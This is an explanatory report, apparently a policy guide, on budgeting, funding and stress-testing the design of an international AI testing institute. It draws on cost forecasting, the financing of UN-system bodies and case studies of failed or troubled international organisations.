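Most errors in cost estimates are underestimates. Optimism bias is the tendency to underestimate a project's cost and duration. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and two colleagues compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects. On average the projects cost 28% more than forecast, and rail projects cost 45% more. Flyvbjerg attributes the overruns partly to honest optimism and partly to promoters who deliberately give low figures to get a project approved. Deliberate underestimates are quite possible in treaty negotiations too, because a government that wants the body has a reason to understate its cost.

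Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference-class forecasting, which grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The assessor looks at how far similar projects went over budget, instead of asking what could go wrong with this one.

1. Choose a group of finished projects that resemble the new one, including the failures.
2. For each, work out the overrun as a percentage of the approved budget.
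3. Put the overruns in order.
4. Decide what chance of staying within budget the founders want, and read off the increase that would have achieved it.

No public dataset of budget overruns exists for AI institutes, so the following figures are invented. Suppose ten comparable public bodies went over their budgets by 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 60, 90 and 200%. Half went over by no more than 25%, so adding 25% to the budget would give the founders an even chance of covering the final cost. Eight went over by no more than 60%, so adding 60% would give them an 80% chance.

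The running budget needs only an even chance of being sufficient, because the council can postpone some tests if money runs short. Adding 25% to $70.3 million gives about $88 million a year. The start-up budget needs a better chance, because an institute that runs out of money before its secure rooms are finished cannot open. Adding 60% to $22 million gives about $35 million. The overruns in the example are measured against budgets that already included contingency, so the assessor can add these percentages on top of contingency without counting the same risk twice.

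Anyone doing a real assessment would have to collect the ten cases. National AI institutes, secure government laboratories and new treaty secretariats would all be suitable. Large construction projects such as the ITER fusion reactor, which is notorious for its overruns, would not be, because the example institute would spend most of its money on staff. When there is no data, British Treasury guidance suggests adding up to 24% to capital cost estimates for standard buildings and up to 200% for equipment and development projects.

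Staff may spend the extra money simply because it is there. The founders can reduce this risk by giving the institute a working budget of $70 million and letting only the council release the other $18 million.

### A $12 million institute and a €31.5 billion laboratory

Proposed AI institutions differ enormously in cost. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes an institute of 14 resident scholars to study how AI competition works and whether safety rules change companies' behaviour. It would cost $11.6 million a year. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues), a paper from the think tank behind the European laboratory blueprint, estimates that a laboratory that builds frontier models would cost €31.5 billion over three years.

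| | Wallsten's institute | Example institute (illustration) | CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $11.6 million | $70 million | $12 billion |
| Permanent staff | 26 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Cost per employee | $0.45 million | $0.47 million | $4 million |
| Computing, per year | $0.3 million, with data | $10.5 million | $9.4 billion, with buildings |

The laboratory would cost about a thousand times as much as the institute because it would have 115 times as many staff and spend nine times as much on each. Nearly all of the extra spending per person would go on computers and the buildings that house them. Higher pay accounts for very little of it. Juijn and colleagues allow €500,000 per employee, while Wallsten expects to pay senior scholars $200,000–300,000, including benefits.

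Wallsten's estimate is a good example for a small body because it itemises the costs and then compares the total with a real institution's spending. The budget includes $1.5 million for 20–30 visiting scholars, $800,000 for workshops and other events, and $800,000 for contingency and reserves. The comparison is with the Santa Fe Institute, a similar research centre that spent $11.4 million in 2022. The low cost assumes that the scholars never need to examine an AI model. If governments later asked them to check a company's safety claims, the budget would no longer be a useful guide.

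The larger estimate is also easy to check, because Juijn and colleagues list their assumptions. They assume the laboratory would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, at €65,000 apiece.

| Item | Calculation from the assumptions | Result | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 200,000 × €65,000 | €13.0 billion | €13 billion |
| Connections between them | 28% + 15% of the chip price | €5.6 billion | €5 billion |
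| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 470 MW × €14 million | €6.6 billion | €6.5 billion |
| Staff | 3,000 × €500,000 × 3 years | €4.5 billion | €4.5 billion |
| Electricity | 470 MW for 3 years at €0.07 per kWh | €0.9 billion | €1.5 billion |
| Other running costs | Allowance | €1.0 billion | €1 billion |
| Total | | €31.5 billion | €31.5 billion |

Electricity comes out €0.6 billion lower than the published figure and the connections €0.6 billion higher, so the total is unchanged and checking it alone would miss both differences. The estimate is about $12 billion a year, slightly above the top of Curl's range for joint research.

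The prices in the paper date from about 2024, and later evidence suggests they were reasonable. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a gigawatt of AI data centre cost $50–60 billion in total. At that rate, 470 megawatts would cost €20–25 billion, compared with the paper's €24.5 billion for chips, connections and buildings. Newer chips also do more calculations per unit of electricity, so the same money would buy a more powerful laboratory.

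But the laboratory's rivals can buy the new chips too. Juijn and colleagues chose 200,000 superchips because they expected that number to be competitive in 2026, and companies have since begun building sites of a gigawatt or more. One gigawatt at Huang's price would cost €43–52 billion. Adding the paper's staff and other running costs, and more electricity, would bring the three-year total to roughly €50–60 billion. Governments that approved the original sum would get a good laboratory, but it would no longer be near the frontier, and they would have to buy new chips after a few years. The Oxford Martin memo's projection of $20.6 billion for the leading cluster in 2028 also looks low already.

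Some kinds of joint research are cheaper. Curl cites the National AI Research Resource, a six-year, $2.6 billion American plan to give researchers outside industry access to computing power and data. A programme that studied only the risks of AI could cost less still, because it would test and adjust existing models.

The example institute is much less exposed to chip prices than a CERN for AI. If the rent for its 400 chips doubled, its yearly cost would rise by $12 million, which the $18 million the council holds would cover. A CERN for AI would need at least another €13 billion if the price of superchips doubled.

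## Decide who pays and test the income

The example institute needs about $70 million a year. Its founders have to find out who would pay, whether the money would arrive on time and what the payers would expect in return.

| Source | What it could give (illustration) | Reliability | Influence over the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | The whole $70.3 million | High, if members stay and pay on time | Members share control, but a large payer can threaten to leave |
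| Voluntary contributions | A few million dollars | Low, because donors can stop | High when donors earmark their gifts |
| Fees for tests | $1 million, if five developers each pay $200,000 | Low without a law that requires the tests | Developers become customers |
| Levy on companies | $70.3 million, from 0.05% of $141 billion in sales | High by law, low if companies volunteer | Low if states collect it |
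| Philanthropy | Start-up money or single projects | Usually a few years at a time | Depends on the conditions and on where the foundation got its money |
| Host-state support | A free or cheap building | Usually high | The host can threaten to withdraw it |
| Endowment | $70.3 million, from $1.8 billion invested at 4% | High, though investments can lose value | Low once the donors have paid |

An endowment would give the institute the most independence, but the founders would have to raise enough money for 25 years of spending before it opened. Host-state support is easier to obtain. Austria, for example, charges the IAEA and other UN bodies a symbolic rent of seven euro cents a year for their Vienna offices. But host-state support can't pay for testers, so assessed contributions have to be the main source of income.

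Curl offers five principles for funding an AI organisation:

1. Base compulsory payments on something that rises with the benefit a member receives.
2. Be flexible with members that cannot pay, but keep penalties for those that will not.
3. Make sure the core work could continue if every voluntary donor stopped giving.
4. Set formal rules for earmarked gifts.
5. Earn some income to reduce the burden on members.

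All five are reasonable for international organisations in general. But for a testing institute, linking payments to benefits is hard, and earning money from the companies it tests is risky.

### How to divide the bill

The UN scale of assessment starts with each country's share of world income, averaged over several years. Countries with heavy foreign debts or low income per person get a discount, and the others make up the difference. Every country pays at least 0.001% of the budget, the least developed countries pay at most 0.01%, and no country pays more than 22%. The 22% cap lowers only the United States' share. China now pays about 20%.

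CERN uses a simpler method, in which members pay in proportion to their net national income, averaged over recent years.

The Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency for international mail, puts each country into a class with a set number of units. It divides its net costs by the total to get the price of one unit. For 2026 the total is 864.1 units, at about CHF 44,000 or CHF 47,000 each depending on the country's group, according to the UPU's *Programme and Budget 2026* (2025). The United States has 62 units, China has 42 and the smallest island states have 0.1.

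These classes spread contributions much more evenly than the UN scale does, with the United States paying only 7% and China 5%. The UPU moved to a system based on the UN scale in 2022, according to the Asian-Pacific Postal Union's *Report of the Joint Sub Committee on the Review of Financial Contributions* (2025). But the change seems to be gradual. In 2026 the United States, China and Japan each went up by two units, while Canada, Britain and Finland each went down by two.

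The World AI Cooperation Organization will base its scale of contributions on members' Universal Postal Union (UPU) classes, and may also consider their level of development and capacity to pay. Magliveras could not see why the drafters chose this model. He describes ten UPU classes and an extra one for the poorest countries, but the UPU's 2026 table has 20 classes.

The UPU's flat shares depend on having 192 members, among them many rich countries. Suppose the Chinese-led organisation started with China, Russia and a country with one unit, such as Kazakhstan. China would pay 67% of the budget, Russia 32% and Kazakhstan less than 2%. New members would not change this quickly. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam all signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). They have only eight units between them,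 so China would still pay 59% if all five joined.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which sets rules for shipping, charges members mainly by the tonnage of their merchant fleets. Panama and Liberia are among its largest payers because foreign shipowners register vessels there. Curl likes this method because the countries that benefit most from the rules pay the most. The World Trade Organization similarly charges members by their share of international trade.

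For a joint AI research project, Curl suggests basing each country's payment on how many of the project's researchers come from that country. If CERN did this, Italy, with 16.1% of its personnel, would pay more than Germany, with 9.3%. The drawback is that a country's bill would rise whenever the organisation hired one of its citizens. Curl expects some members to manipulate the system, and would cap payments and require hiring by merit.

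The example institute has no good equivalent of tonnage. Its main product is a warning about a dangerous model, which is useful to all 12 members, but nobody can measure how much each benefits. Charging by computing power would penalise members for building data centres, even ones unrelated to frontier models. National income is only a rough guide to benefit, but finance ministries already have the figures, and governments are unlikely to hold back growth to reduce their fee.

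### What each member would pay

If members of the example institute paid in proportion to income, the largest would pay 25% of the budget. Capping its share at 22% would shift 3% of the budget to the other 11 members. Together they would pay 78% instead of 75%, so each would pay 4% more.

| Members (illustration) | No cap | With a 22% cap | With the cap, after the largest leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
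| Largest member | 25%, $17.6 million | 22%, $15.5 million | – |
| Next three, each | 15%, $10.5 million | 15.6%, $11.0 million | 20%, $14.1 million |
| Other eight, each | 3.75%, $2.6 million | 3.9%, $2.7 million | 5%, $3.5 million |

These amounts cover the central budget. If the council released all $18 million it holds for cost overruns, every bill would be about 25% higher.

The cap costs each small member about $105,000 a year. In return, the institute depends less on one government. If the largest member left, the others would have to pay 28% more to keep the budget the same, because their share would rise from 78% to 100%. Without the cap, they would have to pay 33% more.

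The cap helps less when a member other than the largest leaves. If one of the three next-largest members withdrew, the largest would still pay 22%, so the other ten would have to pay 25% more. Without a cap, all 11 remaining members would share the shortfall and each would pay about 18% more. The founders could suspend the cap for a few years after a departure, though the largest member may have joined because of it.

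Two departures would be much worse. If the largest member and one of the next three left, the cap would limit the two remaining large members to 22% each, and the eight small members would each pay 7%, or $4.9 million. That is about 80% more than they agreed to pay at the start, and some parliaments would refuse.

The treaty should therefore specify how much of a funding gap the members will fill. They might cover half and cut the budget by the rest. Under that split, if the largest member left, the other members' bills would rise by 14% and the institute would lose $7.7 million, or 11% of its budget. A two-year notice period, rather than the one year the World AI Cooperation Organization requires, would give the institute time to shrink without breaking staff contracts.

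### When the largest payer leaves

A founding member and the largest payer can leave an international body, as the United States has shown since 2025. President Trump ordered withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2025, and it took effect a year later with about $260 million in American dues unpaid. The United States also announced that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the IPCC.

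The WHO cut its 2026–27 budget by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and merged 76 headquarters departments into 34, according to an article on a Taiwanese news site (林, 2026, *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*). It also lost about a quarter of its 9,401 staff. Several other countries reduced their funding after the United States decided to withdraw. The example institute's calculation assumes that everyone else stays and pays more, so a 28% increase may be too optimistic.

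An organisation also cannot count on a rival power to replace the money. In May 2025 China promised the WHO an extra $500 million over five years, but 林 reports that 17 months later nobody had found a record of any payment. Even if China paid in full, $100 million a year would cover less than a fifth of the budget cut. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports that China had become the largest assessed contributor by June 2026.

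The WHO has survived by shrinking. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported that the WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, denied in September that the organisation was in crisis and said there would be no new wave of cuts. One candidate to succeed him, Indonesia's health minister, thinks that members must pay more and that the WHO should reconsider its spending priorities instead of seeking replacement funds (CNA's *Countries must pay more towards WHO* (2026)). A large health agency can drop some programmes and keep others, but the example institute has only one, so a similar cut would mean fewer tests.

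### When members pay late

Late payment can nearly stop an organisation even in a year when it eventually collects all its dues. In 2024 the UN received 102.9% of that year's dues, because some members also paid old debts. But 15.2% arrived only in December, according to the UN's *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025). By November the UN had borrowed about $607 million, more than two months of dues, from its reserves and the accounts of closed tribunals, and it still almost ran out of cash.

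The next two years were worse. China paid its 2025 dues in full only on 29 October, and 145 of the 193 members had paid in full by 1 December (Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025)). At the end of April 2026, members owed the regular budget about $2.8 billion, according to a UN press summary. That summer the UN's finance chief said, "We don't have cash beyond August" (The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026)). The United States owed about $2 billion from earlier years, and China owed $430 million for 2026. In September members owed more than $6.5 billion in all (Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026)). India was still complaining about unpaid dues in October (The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026)).

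Cutting the UN's budget has not solved the problem of late payment. Members approved $3.45 billion for 2026, $270 million less than in 2025, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. The UN also abolished about 2,900 posts. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that a smaller budget does not make members pay on time.

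A UN rule made the shortage worse. According to a UN summary, the organization had to return unspent money to members as credits against future dues at the end of each budget period, even if the money was unspent only because members had paid late. A hiring freeze caused by late payment therefore reduced the next year's income too. The General Assembly suspended the rule on 30 June 2026. The example institute should give credits only to members that have paid in full, and only when its reserve is full.

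The institute can work out how large a reserve it needs from the dates on which members pay. If it spends the same amount every month, the shortage at any point in the year, measured in months of spending, is:

months passed − (12 × share of the year's dues received)

The reserve must cover the largest shortage of the year. Under the 22% cap, the eight small members together pay 31.2% of the dues, enough for 3.74 months. All members except the largest together pay 78%, enough for 9.36 months.

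| Who pays when (illustration) | Worst point | Reserve needed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pays on 1 November, the rest on 1 January | End of October | 10 − 9.36 = 0.6 months |
| Four largest pay on 1 July, the rest on 1 January | End of June | 6 − 3.74 = 2.3 months |
| Largest pays nothing, the rest pay on 1 January | End of December | 12 − 9.36 = 2.6 months |
| Largest pays nothing, the next three pay on 1 September, the rest on 1 January | End of August | 8 − 3.74 = 4.3 months |

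A reserve of three months, or $17.6 million, would cover everything except the last case. Covering that too would take about $25 million, which may be more than finance ministries will let the institute hold, so the council might plan a temporary spending freeze instead. Members could build the reserve by paying 5% extra for five years, but paying their full shares at the start would be safer because the institute would be most exposed then. Those shares are $3.9 million for the largest member and $0.7 million for each of the eight smallest. The reserve should be separate from the money for cost overruns, since chip prices could rise in the same year that a member fails to pay.

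Curl's mix of flexibility and penalties is useful here. During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece could not easily pay both CERN and its own research institutes, so CERN temporarily suspended its fees and kept it as a member. The UN suspends the voting rights of governments that can pay but do not, as it did with Lebanon in 2023. But a UN member loses its vote only once it owes two full years of dues, which is far too long for an institute with three months of reserves. The example institute could suspend a member's vote after six months and its early briefings after nine, while still warning every member about serious dangers.

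### Donors and their conditions

Voluntary contributions appeal to founders because parliaments don't have to make a permanent commitment. These contributions can grow to make up most of an organisation's income. In 2024 Curl put the voluntary share at over 75% of the WHO's budget and 95% of the International Organization for Migration's.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) tries to steady its voluntary income with a scale that suggests how much each country should give to its main flexible fund. Over six years, the fund's yearly income rose from $70 million to $90 million, and the number of contributing countries rose from 85 to 104. UNEP then expected at best $80 million in 2025 and a further 10% drop in 2026 because some of its largest donors were cutting back, according to UNEP's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions* (2025). The larger number of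 donors gave the fund little protection because a few of them provided most of the money.

Curl worries about influence as well as reliability. The Star notes that China gives the WHO little voluntary funding, which weakens some observers' claim that the WHO was slow to declare COVID-19 an emergency because it feared losing that money. But the WHO did need China's permission to send experts and its help in getting data. The example institute will depend on developers for access in the same way, so secure funding alone won't make it independent.

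The core work should still be able to survive without donors. Suppose members of the example institute agreed to pay only $55 million and hoped that donors would give the other $15.3 million. If the donors stopped giving, the institute would lose more than its computing budget of $10.5 million. Donations are safer for extras, such as tests in more languages or training for officials from poorer countries.

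For earmarked gifts, Curl recommends three rules from the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas: require a minimum number of donors for each project, limit the share that one donor may pay, and define in advance which conditions are acceptable. The example institute might let a donor restrict a gift to research on biological risks, but not to tests of one country's models. If each donor could pay at most 25% of a project, every donor-funded project would need at least four donors. The institute could also cap what it takes from any one donor at 5% of its yearly income, or about $3.5 million.

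The World AI Cooperation Organization has looser rules. It may take money from outside governments, companies and individuals if its Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. Magliveras mentions no limit on the size of a gift. A Council short of money might be too willing to decide that a large gift would not distort those purposes.

Pooling weakens the link between a donor and a project, because donors pay into a common fund and somebody else decides how to spend it. The proposed Global Fund for AI would work this way, according to the UN (2025) report on voluntary financing for AI capacity-building. Donors would sit on its steering committee alongside UN bodies and representatives of recipient countries, and independent panels would assess the projects. The fund would publish its contributions and decisions. At the example institute, the board of experts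 could choose the projects, so donors would not know beforehand which ones their money would support.

The UN also suggests copying the bonds that pay for vaccines through Gavi. Governments sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10–20 years, and investors buy bonds backed by those pledges. Gavi gets the money at once, and the governments' payments later repay the investors. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. The example institute's start-up cost of about $22 million is too small to justify issuing bonds, but the institute could ask donors for the same kind of pledge. A donor legally bound to pay for ten years cannot withdraw its funding because it dislikes a report.

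### Money from the companies

Frontier AI companies create the risks and earn money from the models, so it is fair to ask them to pay for testing. They can also afford it. Curl reports that publicly traded companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with one American financial reporting law.

Curl estimates that an AI organisation could raise $10 million a year if member states required about 45 leading companies to pay roughly $200,000 each for an audit. Multiplying those figures gives $9 million, which Curl rounds up. That would be 13% of the example institute's budget, but the institute cannot require audits. If only the five leading developers agreed to pay, it would receive $1 million.

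A fee of $200,000 would also be well below cost. A full test costs about $770,000, made up of about $620,000 for 80 person-weeks of staff time and $150,000 for using the model. If developers paid the full cost of 24 tests a year, the institute would earn $18.5 million from them, more than it would get from its largest member. Developers, who could refuse the next test, would then be its biggest group of payers.

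Dependence on fees is most dangerous when the customer can go elsewhere. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities and could take their business to a more generous agency. The US drug regulator gets nearly half its budget from industry fees, and critics think this makes it too friendly to companies, but a company that wants to sell a medicine in the United States cannot choose another regulator. AI developers can already choose the American or British institute, so the example institute's position would be closer to a rating agency's.

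Other ways of earning money carry less risk. The standards body ISO got nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on standards, and the International Telecommunication Union recovers about a fifth of its budget through publication sales and filing fees. The UPU expects sales to provide 19% of its 2026 budget, and it requires its sales activities to cover their own costs so that member countries' dues do not subsidise them. The example institute publishes its methods for free, but it could sell training courses to companies it does not test.

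A levy can raise more than fees because it spreads the cost over a company's sales. The UN suggests that large technology platforms donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of relevant transactions to the Global Fund. At 0.05%, a levy on $141 billion in transactions would fund the example institute. Because the levy would be voluntary, companies could stop paying after an unwelcome test result. The UN cites the airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health body. That is weak evidence for a voluntary levy, because airlines collect the charge where national law requires it.

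It would be safer for member states to collect a compulsory levy from developers under their own laws and pay the institute their normal assessed contributions. For example, if developers sold $20 billion of AI services a year in the 12 countries, a levy of 0.35% on those sales would cover the institute's whole budget. The institute would receive the same amount whether or not a particular company paid, so no developer could punish the institute by withholding money.

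A levy could still cause trouble with Washington, which has threatened tariffs over other countries' taxes on digital services because they fall mainly on American companies. Developers might also refuse early access in response. Members may disagree about whether to accept those risks, so the treaty should fix what each government owes and let it decide whether to raise the money from AI companies or general taxes.

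## Test the design against the ways earlier bodies failed

An assessor can look for weak points in a new design by studying how often earlier international organisations ended and what went wrong in a few well-documented cases. This history is useful because nearly every international organisation looks sound when governments sign its founding text.

### How often international organisations end

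*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) covers 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist, although political scientists had long assumed that such organisations almost never die. The count includes only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. It leaves out bodies that other international organisations created, so it is a poor guide to the prospects of a unit inside the UN.

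| How the organisation ended | Number | Share of the 218 |
|---|---|---|
| A new organisation formally replaced it | 61 | 28% |
| Its members dissolved it | 58 | 27% |
| It did nothing for ten years | 48 | 22% |
| It merged with another or became part of one | 40 | 18% |
| Its treaty expired, or the cause is unknown | 11 | 5% |

The 39% figure overstates the danger, because in 101 of the 218 cases another organisation took over at least some of the work. The other 117 cases are 21% of all the organisations in the study.

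Of the 561 organisations studied, 47 (about 8%) ended within ten years of their founding. About 20% ended within twenty years, which is about half of the 218 that ended in total. The 20% figure is slightly too low because the youngest organisations had not reached twenty years when the study ended. Based on the ten-year figure, a new body has roughly a nine in ten chance of lasting ten years, if the decade is an ordinary one. The share of existing organisations that ended varied widely by decade, from 5% in the 1980s to 18% in the 1990s and 29% in the 1940s.

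An organisation's risk of ending also depends on the kind of work it does. In any given year, technical and scientific organisations were about 40% less likely to end than economic ones, after allowing for differences such as size and region. Security organisations did worst, with a risk of ending without a successor about 80% higher than that of economic organisations. The First World War and its aftermath ended two of 19 technical bodies and both security bodies. The example institute falls between the technical and security groups, because it does technical work on a subject governments treat as a matter of national security.

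### Which designs last

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied a sample of 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014. In 2014, 89 still existed, 36 had ended outright, 16 had been formally replaced and nine had become part of another body.

The feature clearly associated with survival was a permanent staff of more than 50. Depending on the model, organisations above that size had between a tenth and a quarter of the risk of dying outright that smaller ones faced. Treaty clauses for withdrawal and amendment made no measurable difference, although they were expected to help by letting members adjust an organisation instead of closing it.

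Only four of the larger bodies closed. Three of them, including the League of Nations, ended after upheavals such as the Second World War. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, is more worrying for anyone planning an AI body, because rapid change in its field and new competition from UNESCO caused it to close.

A large staff may be a sign of government support rather than the reason an organisation survives, because governments give more staff to organisations they value. Debre and Dijkstra accept this and claim only a correlation, so their result doesn't show that hiring more than 50 people would help a body survive. Exact staff numbers were also missing for 50 of the 150 organisations, mostly ones that had failed, and the researchers counted an organisation as small if they found no sign of a sizeable staff. A failed organisation that left few records would probably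 have been counted as small whatever its real size, which could exaggerate the link between staff size and survival.

Organisations that used majority voting were at high risk of failing in their first years, but after about a decade they did better than those that needed consensus. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that voting coalitions become more stable over time.

Losing a member is usually less serious than founders fear. According to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which covers 1815 to 2014, one departure often makes no difference to how long an organisation lasts, while several make it more likely to end. When the dominant country in a region leaves, its departure can even prompt reforms that strengthen the organisation. The WHO has so far continued without its largest funder, although it had to shrink.

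### Survival without much use

An organisation can last for decades and achieve very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 that had promised freer trade among their members. Gray counted an organisation as alive if it was active and its members traded with one another at least as much as a standard economic model predicted from factors such as their size and distance apart. Active organisations whose members traded less than that were "zombies". About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

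Trade is a rough measure of success, because an organisation may do well at something else. The West African bloc ECOWAS did little for trade but later built what many consider the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa. Even so, bodies that meet every year without making progress are evidently common, and the survival studies count them as successes.

Gray found that the living organisations tended to have secretariats that could attract good staff and act without asking governments first. The location of the headquarters affects recruitment. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, partly to honour the country's prime minister. Guyana later became much poorer and its capital more dangerous, and the secretariat struggled to fill senior posts. The example institute's founders will face similar pressure to reward a government with the headquarters,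 and they should ask testers where they would be willing to live.

For a testing institute, the equivalent of trade would be decisions, so the founders could count how often a government or developer did something differently because of a report. The number of reports would be a poor substitute because an organisation can be very active and still have little effect, as Gray (2026) points out in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*. Gray adds that a quiet period is not always a bad sign. The body that coordinated Marshall Plan aid in Europe lost its purpose in the 1950s, but its members kept meeting and turned it into the OECD in 1961.

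Survival figures also leave out most of the failures that people remember. Of the five cases that follow, only the Global Partnership on AI would count as having ended. The IAEA, ITER and the OPCW still operate, and the Biological Weapons Convention is still in force.

### Iraq's hidden nuclear programme

Iraq had accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. Through the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing missing. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider rights. Within months they uncovered a large programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover.

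The inspectors had checked declared material at agreed places, as their rules required. In principle the agency could demand a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used that power to look for a secret site. Governments that had intelligence about Iraq did not routinely share it.

Ten years earlier, in 1981, Roger Richter, who had just resigned as an IAEA inspector, publicly warned the US Senate that safeguards could not reliably expose a weapons programme in Iraq. The agency defended its system.

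Even after such an embarrassing discovery, the design change took six years. The agency's Board approved the Additional Protocol in May 1997. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, sometimes with two hours' notice, and take samples from the surroundings to look for traces of secret work.

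An AI institute would be in the same position if a developer showed it one model and kept a more capable one for internal use.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans these weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. An early sign was a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk that killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but the cause was a leak from a military laboratory. No international body had the right to inspect the site.

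In 1995, negotiators began work on a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits to laboratories. In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft, arguing that visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose its defence research and companies' trade secrets. The talks required consensus, so the rejection ended them.

The American argument was partly right, because a weapons laboratory can be small and much of its equipment is the same as a vaccine maker's. Supporters of the protocol replied that visits did not have to be perfect, because even a modest chance of discovery would make cheating harder. The members never found out which side was right. In 2006 they gave the convention a support office with three staff. In December 2022 they set up a working group that put verification back on the agenda, but the convention still has no inspectors.

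Biology is a closer comparison for AI than uranium is, because in both fields inspectors have no simple quantity to measure, harmless and harmful work look alike, and private companies hold many of the secrets. AI companies are likely to raise the same objections to inspection visits. In biology, as with the test ban treaty, one important government's refusal was enough to stop the main task from starting.

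### ITER's cost and delays

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in the south of France. When they signed the agreement in 2006, they expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and to start experiments in 2016. Under the 2024 plan, research will start in 2034, and cost estimates exceed €20 billion. Nobody can give an exact total because the members contribute mostly parts rather than money.

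These in-kind contributions were a large part of the problem. Every government wanted its own companies to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so the members divided the components among themselves. Six of the seven members make the superconducting cable for a single set of magnets. Each member has its own agency to place the contracts, and for years the head of the project had no authority over those agencies. If the central team changed the design, some member had to find the extra money, and it argued against the change.

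An assessor could have predicted the trouble in 2006, because the members had divided up the parts before they finished the design. An outside management review in 2013 criticised the project's leadership and slow decisions. Bernard Bigot took over as head in 2015 and brought the national agencies into a joint board, with a central fund to pay for design changes. This helped, but the members kept in-kind contributions. Large sections of the reactor vessel later arrived with edges that did not fit and needed long repairs.

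Some of the problems were outside the organisation's control. Nobody had built such a machine before, and the pandemic closed factories. But the divided authority made each technical problem slower and more expensive to solve. A testing institute could repeat the mistake, for example by letting each member supply its own team, computers and test methods.

### The removal of the OPCW's head

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the OPCW, the body that oversees the convention banning chemical weapons. The United States supported his reappointment in May 2000, according to CBS News, but less than two years later it started a campaign to remove him, accusing him of mismanagement. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent inspectors there while Washington was considering war. Both explanations may be partly true.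 The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that other members had also complained about management.

The Americans first failed to win a majority on the 41-member Executive Council. A month later they got a special session of all members, and their delegation suggested that the United States might withhold its dues if Bustani stayed, the Sun Journal reported. Those dues were roughly $12 million a year, or 22% of a budget that the GAO put at about $54 million. The threat was more frightening because the organisation was already short of money.

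On 22 April 2002 the members removed Bustani by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions (Brugger 2002, *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*). The rule required two thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, and the motion passed easily with 87%. But slightly less than half of the 98 states that could vote supported the removal. Another 15 had registered for the session but could not vote because they owed too much (OPCW 2002). If the rule had required two thirds of all the states entitled to vote, the Americans would have needed 66 votes.

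According to the OPCW, the American delegation quoted and criticised a document in which Bustani had warned members that future heads would depend on the "whims, and perceptions of one, or a few, major contributors". In July 2003 a tribunal of the International Labour Organization set aside his dismissal, but by then he had a successor. *Casenote: The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* notes that it was unusual for judges to overrule a vote by an organisation's full membership.

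The members did not amend the convention to protect later heads, and the quarrel did not solve the money problem. Boyd (2002), in *OPCW Fails to Agree on Budget, Russian Request for Extension*, reports that the council could not agree on a 2003 budget that September, although voluntary contributions from several countries had eased the shortage.

The body's finances were an early sign that it was easy to threaten, because many members were in arrears, it had no large reserve and one country paid more than a fifth of the bill. Its voting rule then let governments that disliked the dismissal abstain, which in practice helped the dismissal pass.

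### The end of the Global Partnership on AI as a separate body

Canada and France led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which started in 2020 with 15 members and brought governments and experts together to work on AI policy. The OECD hosted its secretariat under an agreement that ran until December 2023. Members could not agree on a new one and extended the old one by six months, according to GPAI (2024). A group of 18 members then considered whether to move the secretariat elsewhere or merge with the OECD's own work on AI. The council chose the merger, which took effect in July 2024.

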